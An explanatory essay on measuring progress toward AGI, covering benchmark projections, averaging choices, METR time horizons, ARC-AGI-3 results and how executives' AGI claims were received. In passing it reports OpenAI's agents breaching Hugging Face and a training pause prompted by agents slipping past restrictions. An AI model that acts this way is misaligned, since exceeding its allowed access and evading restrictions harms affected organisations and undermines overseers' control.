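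The maximum score also requires more than the definition suggests. The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but in the paper, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. Many college graduates would presumably fall short of AGI by this standard.

### The straight line to 2029

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months, or slightly more than a point a month. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 41 more months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

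The straight line reaches 95% in about September 2028, which is close to a forecast by Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Khoja and Hiscott looked at what each domain still lacked and how hard it would be to fix, rather than simply extending the line.

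The line depends on several assumptions. The first is that progress is linear, though many curves would also fit two points. If the score keeps roughly doubling every 29 months, as it did between the two models, it will reach 100% in mid-2027. If it instead closes the same share of the remaining gap every 29 months, it won't reach 95% until 2035 and will never quite reach 100%.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses Nelson Goodman's philosophical version of this problem. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the theory that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the theory that emeralds first examined after a certain date will be blue, because the theories disagree only about emeralds nobody has examined. People reject the second theory because of what else they know about emeralds. To choose between the curves for AGI, they would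 similarly need to know what is causing the score to rise and whether that cause will continue.

Extending the line also assumes that every point is equally hard to earn, which the scores for individual domains make doubtful. The last column of the table shows the result of extending a separate straight line for each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points missing | Full marks at the same pace |
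|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Early 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 | Already reached |
| Math | 4 | 10 | 0 | Already reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | Late 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 | Early 2029 |
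| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 | Early 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | Never |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 | Early 2029 |

By this method AGI never arrives, because the definition requires full marks in every domain and GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 in three of them. Of the 43 missing points, 23 are in those three domains. Reading, writing and math accounted for 10 of the 30 points gained and are already at full marks, so another domain would have to improve faster for the total to keep rising at the same pace.

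But a forecast of "never" is no more believable than one of 2029. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and anyone who assumed the next models would too would have been badly wrong. Khoja and Hiscott think long-term memory needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. They expect ordinary research and engineering to solve nearly everything else. They may be right, but the trend in past scores can't show when a breakthrough will come, particularly if the scores haven't changed.

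A model can also improve a great deal at something before it earns a point for it. GPT-5, like GPT-4, earned neither of the two points for visual reasoning. Yet on part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o the year before. People average 88.9%.

A model's strengths can also hide its weaknesses. Current models don't keep learning after training, but a model with a large working memory can reread months of notes at the start of each session and seem to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and warn that mistaking such workarounds for real breadth can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive. The workaround takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

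### How the average changes the date

The score and the projected date also depend on how the domains are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the psychological theory, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. If long-term memory storage counted for 28 points and the other domains for 8 each, GPT-5 would score about 46%, and the straight line would reach 100% in early 2031 instead of early 2029.

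Adding up the points also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. He applies several kinds of average to the same domain scores. With two domains, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 30, and their harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, is 18. Two scores of 50 would give 50 on all three.

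Fourati's own measure uses the same models and test results but averages the scores from a range of such formulas, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean. It puts GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. (He uses an earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5's ordinary average, but the one-point difference hardly matters.) The score rose 17 points in 29 months. At the same pace, the remaining 76 points would take almost 11 years, and AGI would arrive in 2036.

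Fourati's main point is sensible, since perfect math doesn't help a system remember yesterday's conversation. But a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If its long-term memory score rose from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean would jump to about 39%. Most people wouldn't think such a small gain in memory had brought the system that much closer to AGI.

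Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% on it is close to the model's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because similar percentages on different tests can represent different amounts of progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total score can mislead. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total, and Burnell and colleagues also chose a profile for their 2026 framework. A profile is less convenient than one number, but it would have shown readers the three flat domains.

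### How many dimensions intelligence has

One number might still be enough if abilities rise together. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, now called *g*, to explain the pattern. If AI systems had a similar factor, a few tests could show roughly how good a model was at everything.

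Krakauer (2026) looked for such a factor in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by treating AI models as test-takers. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks, he calculated the single combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people, so AI models look more one-dimensional than people by this measure.

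Much of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the factor's share fell to 77%. He also compared models released around the same time. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when most laboratories were building larger versions of similar models, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks the share fell because laboratories had begun to specialize. He also found that after taking out the general factor, models unusually good at the hardest science questions tended to be worse at grade-school arithmetic problems.

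These results are tentative because each of the two periods had only seven models with complete scores. A second factor, separating deep reasoning from broad recall, seemed to appear after September 2024, but Krakauer had only four models from that period, too few to confirm it statistically.

He concludes that AI is moving toward a wider variety of abilities rather than toward AGI. The data don't show that, because a common factor describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. If ten models all scored between 95% and 97% on every test, their small differences might be random, in which case no common factor would explain them, yet all ten would be good at everything tested. The factor could also be very strong among ten models that were mediocre at everything.

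Krakauer also turns the factor into a score from 0 to 100, on which GPT-4 gets 58. A score of 100 is the level of the best model in the sample, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, so the 58 can't be compared with GPT-4's AGI score of 27%. His five main benchmarks cover knowledge, science, math and coding, so they couldn't have revealed the lack of long-term memory, however strong the common factor was.

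The economist Robin Hanson asks on his blog, Overcoming Bias, whether an AI that developers make superhuman in a few areas will then learn everything else far more easily, or whether they will have to put great effort into each area separately. He describes this as asking how many dimensions intelligence has. People who are good at math tend to learn other hard subjects well, so a country could do fairly well by giving its most important jobs to its best math students. But it wouldn't get rich by training everyone mainly in math, because the rest of the economy would benefit too little.

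Hanson bets that intelligence consists mostly of many particular skills. Even if AI soon became vastly better at math and coding, he expects that AI would take decades to spread through most of the economy. If he is right, someone estimating the distance to AGI has to look at each kind of work separately, and the kind where AI improves most slowly may matter most. Others expect AI to learn a few general ways of learning and then pick up the remaining skills quickly, in which case a trend in math and coding would be good evidence of how close AGI is.

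Evidence from paid work gives Hanson some support, since models that match professionals on most GDPval tasks still fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index. But scores on that index have risen quickly, so the delay between models gaining one skill and another may be years instead of decades.

Even a mathematically exact measure of general intelligence depends on a choice of what to count. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed rating a machine by its expected performance across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. According to Notes from the Circus, Hutter and Jan Leike examined the proposal in 2015 and found that simplicity depends on which formal computer is used to judge it, so changing that computer can change how machines rank. With some choices of computer, a machine that does nothing can score almost as high as possible.

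### Hours as a unit

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it is measured in time, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes skilled people. The model succeeds more often on shorter tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

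METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. The AGI score slightly more than doubled between the same two models. Both results can be right, because time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can handle in one kind of work, while the AGI score measures how many kinds of ability it has.

Horizons grew quickly in early 2026. *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) records METR's February estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record of 6.6 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, reached 6.5 hours. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic has since given a figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

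The doubling time depends on the starting year. In METR's January table, it is 89 days measured from 2024, 131 days from 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are about four months, though the institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

To turn this into a distance, someone also has to choose a horizon that counts as AGI. The table shows how long it would take to get from 16 hours to a working week (40 hours), month (160 hours) or year (2,000 hours).

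| Doubling time | Working week | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 13 months | 28 months |
| 196 days | 9 months | 21 months | 45 months |

The answers range from four months to almost four years, and METR's data doesn't show which column to use. Some generally intelligent people never do a task that takes a year.

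METR's tests have also reached a ceiling. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a test needs tasks that models often fail as well as tasks they often complete. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. To confirm that a task takes people about 160 hours, METR would have to pay several skilled workers for about a month each. The measure has therefore become least precise for the most capable models.

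A software horizon may not carry over to other work either. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, longer projects were no harder for models than shorter ones. Reynolds warns that good evidence for each step of an argument isn't good evidence for the conclusion unless the steps connect. One study may show that a model completes long software tasks, and another that lawyers work faster with an AI product, but together they don't show that the model could do a lawyer's job. He gives the example of companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how the tools were built. A later test found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

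### When a benchmark runs out

Even on a single benchmark, a percentage may reveal little about how much distance is left. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but when ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness in September, so AI closed most of the gap in six months.

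Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with the other harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests. That harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage what stays in Astra's context, while the standard one works the same way for every company's models. Working without the preserved reasoning is like solving an unfamiliar puzzle while someone takes away your notes after every move. You might work out that the red button opens the door, then have to work it out again.

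The standard score is fairer for comparing OpenAI's Astra with Claude, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software built for it. But the 37-point gap can't measure how much the model still has to improve if changing that software is enough to close it. And if 99.9% measured progress toward AGI, Astra would be almost there, which even ARC Prize doesn't claim. The benchmark doesn't test, for example, whether a system can remember a client's preferences for a year.

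### The direction and the destination

A comparison from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, helps explain why people can agree that AI is progressing and still argue about AGI. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Chicago doesn't need to decide at the start whether "Chicago" means the city limits or a particular hotel, but the difference matters once they reach the suburbs. Similarly, the direction toward AGI is clear from far away, and the exact definition matters more as AI gets closer.

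GPT-4 was far enough from human abilities for scores to show progress. GPT-5 matched or beat it in all ten domains, so no weighting of the domains could rank GPT-5 lower. GPT-5 also had a longer time horizon. These measures are good evidence that AI was moving toward human abilities, and they show how fast it was improving on the tasks people had thought to test.

Stages and scores are much worse at showing what remains than what has been achieved. Projections from the same two models' scores put AGI in 2029 or 2036, depending on how the scores are averaged, and the difference comes mainly from one ability that neither model had. A direct test of that ability would be more useful than another projection. A tester could teach a system something in January, let it work on other things, and check in June whether it could still use the lesson.

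## How executives' dates for AGI have been received

Since 2024, the heads of AI companies have said that AGI is a few years away, nearly here or already here, usually without specifying what would have to happen for them to be right.

### Thirteen claims and how they turned out

Some of the earliest claims were among the clearest. In March 2024, Huang told an audience at Stanford that within five years AI would probably do well on every test people could think to give it. He added that by other definitions AGI might be much further off. A month later Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in an interview on X that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year or within two years.

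Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI," meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in March 2025 that he expected AGI to start emerging over the next five to ten years.

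The table adds the best-known claims by OpenAI's leaders. These claims aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often executives are right in general.

| Date | Who | Claim | Definition given | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Huang | AI will do well on every test given to people | The tests, but no list of them | 2029 | Not due |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI will be smarter than the smartest human | None beyond those words | April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
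| October 2024 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" could arrive | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 2026 at the earliest | Can't be scored |
| December 2024 | Altman | AGI will come sooner than most people think | None | None | Can't be scored |
| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | "As we have traditionally understood it" | None | Can't be scored |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI will start to emerge | All the complicated abilities people have | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |
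| September 2025 | Altman | "Extraordinarily capable models" will exist | None | 2030 | Not due |
| Early 2026 | Altman | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | None | Already | Withdrawn within days |
| August 2026 | Altman | OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI | His own judgment | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| August 2026 | Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research | OpenAI is about 80% of the way to AGI | None | None | Can't be scored |
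| September 2026 | Brockman | "I think we're there" | Left to the reader | Already | Can't be scored |
| September 2026 | Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None | Already | Can't be scored |
| November 2026 | Altman | AI is "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists | None | Already | Can't be scored |

Seven of the thirteen predictions can't be scored because the speaker never defined the terms or made no claim that could prove false. Musk's two-year deadline is the only one that has passed, and he missed it. Shortly before it passed, the leading models still failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3. Musk could reply that a machine can be smarter than anyone and still be bad at puzzles, but then it is hard to see what would have counted against his prediction.

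Amodei's similar-sounding claim is much harder to prove wrong. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a January 2025 TIME article, Amodei and Musk, both competitors of Altman, thought AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026. Because the claim is only that this "could" happen, Amodei won't have been wrong if it doesn't.

Altman's January 2025 blog post also predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. People used agents to write software in 2025, so a lenient grader would call the prediction correct, but a stricter one would need to know how large a change counts as material, which Altman didn't specify.

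### Altman's changing use of the word

Altman's claims about AGI are hard to compare because he keeps changing how he describes it. Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, quotes Altman's guess that OpenAI would reach AGI early and that "it will matter much less" than people think. Less than two years before, the company had said that AGI could "elevate humanity." An AGI that matters less is presumably easier to build, so the early date may partly reflect a smaller goal.

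In January 2025, Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term." PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he said you could find people who would call each of OpenAI's five levels AGI, which would mean that OpenAI had known how to build something some people would call AGI since it reached Level 1.

The same month, a post by the AI writer Gwern Branwen helped spread rumors that OpenAI had secretly made a breakthrough. Altman denied that the company had built AGI and told his fans to lower their expectations. Fortune (2025) also quotes him as saying that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days." Two thousand days would end in 2030 and five thousand in 2038, so the phrase allows for a range of eight years.

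By August 2025 Sam Altman was avoiding the term, which Fortune (2025) found striking in someone whose company was "built on AGI hype." A month later he gave the 2030 date listed in the table, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) called it his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. Windows Central reported that near the end of the year he suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by" and admitted that "we never defined that."

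Early in 2026 Sam Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one," and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks. In July he said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't prove that it had.

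Some of this may be an honest response to a vague word. Someone who thinks AGI is a gradual development with no clear endpoint could say that we are nearly there, that we have passed it, and that the question is silly, and mean much the same thing each time. But these remarks are of little use to someone who wants to know when to expect a particular change.

### AGI by the end of 2026

Altman's most definite deadline is now a few weeks away. Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura* (2026) reports that Altman told the magazine that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI.

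The prediction has a clear date, but it is about Altman's own opinion, so any system that satisfied him would fulfill it. OpenAI would also only need to have the system, not release it, so outsiders might have no way to judge it.

Altman expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model that could invent new things in a meaningful way, an ability he considers especially close to AGI. TIME watched a demonstration in which 16 agents split up a research-level math problem, worked on the parts separately, and assembled a possible proof. Altman could reasonably say that he has already met his deadline if inventing things in mathematics is enough. The evidence is much weaker if the system must also invent things in other fields, because outsiders still dispute how much Claude contributed to the best-known example in biology.

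The TIME interview in which Altman gave his date for AGI appeared on August 26. In an episode that Sources' *Trailer* dates to September 1, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term." Information Age reports that he also described AGI as "sort of" here or "close, at least," and thought that declaring it would have no significance.

He doesn't seem to have mentioned the deadline since. At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on November 2, he said that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, but "now it's mostly smarter than them." He also said that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of" white-collar jobs, according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. That sounds a little like the charter definition, but "mostly," "a lot" and "parts" make the claim so weak that it is probably true.

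On December 1, he told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He thought that what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. The account in Business Standard (2026) mentions neither AGI nor the deadline.

Chen's estimate that OpenAI is about 80% of the way to AGI comes from the same TIME article as Altman's deadline. Infobae notes that this is an internal estimate, not a scientific measurement, and that there is no universal scale for measuring such progress. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Altman's deadline. OpenAI was about 128 months old in August 2026. If it had covered 80% of the distance at a steady pace, the remaining 20% would take another 32 months, until April 2029. To finish by December, OpenAI would have to go about eight times as fast. Chen may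 well expect progress to speed up that much, but the 80% figure alone is not evidence that it will.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman's claim at a September 3, 2026 press briefing on the release of GPT-6 Astra got far more attention than any of these. He acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing," then suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would decide it had been created around that time, and that "it might be about this model." He also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

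In Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he explained that he felt this way because models were solving math problems that had been open for a hundred years and people could also use them in business and in their personal lives. In other words, he thought AI had become very capable and very broad, which are the two dimensions of DeepMind's grid. But he didn't say how capable or broad AI had to be to count as AGI.

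The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports the most direct claim, citing The Washington Post. Brockman said he would leave readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, then added, "I think we're there."

This was a personal opinion and apparently not a formal declaration by OpenAI. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to The New Stack, as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Altman had also used the word "spiritual" when he took back the claim he made to Forbes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by introducing the model as the smartest and best-aligned in the world and cites its benchmark results, but doesn't introduce it as AGI.

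Many readers would have missed this distinction. Franzen (2026) used the charter definition in VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* and wrote that OpenAI itself considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is a much higher standard than the charter's "most." Brockman had left the verdict to readers, and these three articles gave them three different standards for judging Astra.

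In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." The interviewer suggested that real AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a scratchpad, a file of notes that it can reread, as long as it behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs.

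That position is reasonable, and DeepMind's researchers would also judge a system by what it can do. But Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds are enough for long tasks, while Brockman thinks notes go "unreasonably far." Someone could settle the disagreement by giving Astra a month of work at an unfamiliar company and comparing its work with a new employee's.

Earlier in 2026, Brockman had also told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI." He considered the question "definitively answered" before OpenAI had released a model that he thought might be AGI, so his claim was still a prediction, though perhaps a good one.

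### Who agreed and who objected

Huang agreed with Brockman the following Monday. His company, Nvidia, makes the chips that AI companies use, and OpenAI is one of its major partners, so he had an interest in good news. His claim also put AGI three years earlier than he had forecast in 2024. The standard he proposed then was doing well on every test people could list, but he didn't show that Astra met it.

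Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at." He pointed out that ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman had boasted about, measures how well a system reasons about and adapts to new situations but leaves out much of the rest of human intelligence.

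Johnson objected to inferring a new era from scores on particular tests. She thinks AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem," since no score can show that a system has become a fundamentally different kind of intelligence. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. This is a strong objection to Brockman's claim, but if the definition is that unstable, it can't be used to show that Astra isn't AGI either.

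Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He had made similar objections for years, including in January 2025, when he rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem. But not all researchers agree with Walsh and Marcus. Agüera y Arcas thinks general AI arrived in 2023, so he would presumably dispute only Brockman's date, which is three years later.

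Most press comment was skeptical, though more about the term "AGI" than about Astra. The Verge stated its view in its headline, *AGI is whatever you want it to be*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* observed that OpenAI was claiming to have reached a threshold it admitted was hard to define. Gizmodo said that hype was common at product launches but that OpenAI seemed especially excited about this one.

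Siegler was harsher, and thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. He found announcing it along with a product flippant, because every headline would repeat the quote and nothing would change overnight. He wrote that AGI was supposedly here, but his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport. He considered it far more important that earlier models had helped supervise Astra's training, since that could be a step toward AI that improves itself.

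Some reporters looked for evidence behind the claim. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval. The omission was odd because OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which GDPval is meant to measure. It doesn't show that Astra did badly, but an older OpenAI model rated slightly higher than Astra on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, so GDPval results might not have helped OpenAI promote Astra as the start of a new era.

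Governments mostly treated a model's AGI status as irrelevant. Brockman said that US officials had examined Astra before its release and had not asked for any changes. The Next Web explains that this was weak reassurance because agencies have no power to approve or block a model under a June 2026 executive order. The order only lets developers choose to give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. The European Commission can evaluate a model if its documentation is inadequate or if a scientific panel raises an alarm. Neither process, as The Next Web describes it, depends on whether a model is AGI.

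Investors' reaction is the hardest to interpret. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters. Investors could pay that because they believed Brockman, because OpenAI's revenue had grown quickly, or because they expected to sell the shares for more, so the valuation can't show whether they believed that AGI had arrived.

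### Whether the dates serve fundraising

Critics have long suspected that executives choose their dates with investors in mind. When Altman announced in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism remarked that the claim "dovetails perfectly" with his business proposal, that OpenAI could succeed if given enough money and computing power. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but thinks it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI," which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. Around the time Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, the company was reportedly seeking another $100 billion, according to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*.

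The most specific evidence of mixed motives is a Wired report, cited by Fortune, that people at OpenAI debated whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress because it could complicate the company's ability to declare that it had achieved AGI. If the report is right, at least some people there saw that a clear standard could hinder a useful announcement.

OpenAI also has less to lose by saying "AGI" now that its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on it. Siegler saw no remaining downside to using the term in marketing. A claim usually means less when the speaker risks nothing by making it, so Brockman's welcome to the AGI era was weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been two years earlier.

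But the argument from incentives can't be tested against executives' statements, because it can explain any of them. Critics can say that Altman was raising money when he announced that AGI was close, managing expectations when he denied having built it, and protecting himself when he called the word irrelevant, and they may be right. Business motives also don't always favor pursuing AGI. In late 2025, when competitors were catching up, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites The Wall Street Journal's suggestion that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive.

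Executives also see models months before the public does, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that an AI company can be more optimistic about its progress in private than it admits in public. This is a good reason to take executives seriously about the next few months, but a much weaker reason to trust a date five or ten years away, because nobody has seen the models of 2031. By this reasoning, Altman's deadline of December 2026 should deserve more weight than Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035, but Hassabis was clearer about what he was predicting.

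Some executives who say that AGI is near also want to slow down, which people who only wanted to sell more AI would be unlikely to want. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argues that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

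On November 30, four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold. The essay cites OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says hurt the company's competitive position.

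OpenAI's pause in training is good evidence that its leaders are sincere about the danger, because it is hard to see why a company that privately thought its models were ordinary software would stop training them. The essays are weaker evidence, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and shared rules would slow OpenAI's rivals too. The pause is not evidence that the leaders' dates for AGI are right. Sincere people often get dates wrong, and the danger that led to the pause was agents slipping past restrictions, which doesn't require AGI.

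The essay also suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the basis for thresholds that could bind the whole industry. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and doesn't propose AGI or its own five levels for this purpose. It calls perplexity the closest approximation of a model's IQ and promises to publish its progress over time. Perplexity has many limitations as a measure of intelligence, but it can be calculated.

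### What forecasters expect

People with less at stake generally give later dates than executives do, but they are usually forecasting something more demanding.

| Forecast | When people made it | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's deadline | August 2026 | OpenAI has a system he considers AGI | End of 2026 (his own date, not a median) |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a form of Turing test | August 2028 |
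| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
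| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. About 1,800 people had answered one of its two questions and about 1,900 the other. The forecast dates are four years apart, which shows how much the wording can matter even among a similar group of people. A system could pass the first question's tests without a body, but to pass the second's it would have to control a robot well enough to build something.

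The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its question leaves out mainly physical jobs, which should make AGI easier to reach, but the forecast dates are still 15 years or more after the later of Metaculus's two dates. This is probably because the question requires AI to outperform the best people in "every" job it covers, so a system that outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were only an average therapist.

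The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Suppose someone accepts that figure and thinks that AGI, if it arrives this century, has an even chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 40% (half of 80%), so the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not must be later than 2050.

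AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed about 2,700 AI researchers, who also gave a 10% chance that machines would meet this standard by 2027. This figure is often overlooked. Anyone who sees a one-in-ten chance of such an enormous change within a few years doesn't think the optimists are absurd. If machines do meet the standard in 2027, the researchers will have been surprised but not necessarily wrong, since they gave it a 10% chance.

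Altman could think that OpenAI will soon have a system he considers AGI and still agree with the experts about when AI will beat top professionals in every office job, so the gap of more than 20 years between their dates may overstate their disagreement. To find out how much they disagree, someone would have to ask him the experts' question. All of these forecasts also predate Astra's release, and many of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

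### How well the skeptics have done

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Test results from the past year show how easy it was to do so. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, was about 5%. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra on a corrected version.

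This should move the experts' dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. If AI improved twice as fast as the median expert expects, all the way to AGI, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to 12, and AGI would arrive in 2038. An error that large would matter to anyone planning a career or a pension, but 2038 is still later than nearly every date the executives have given.

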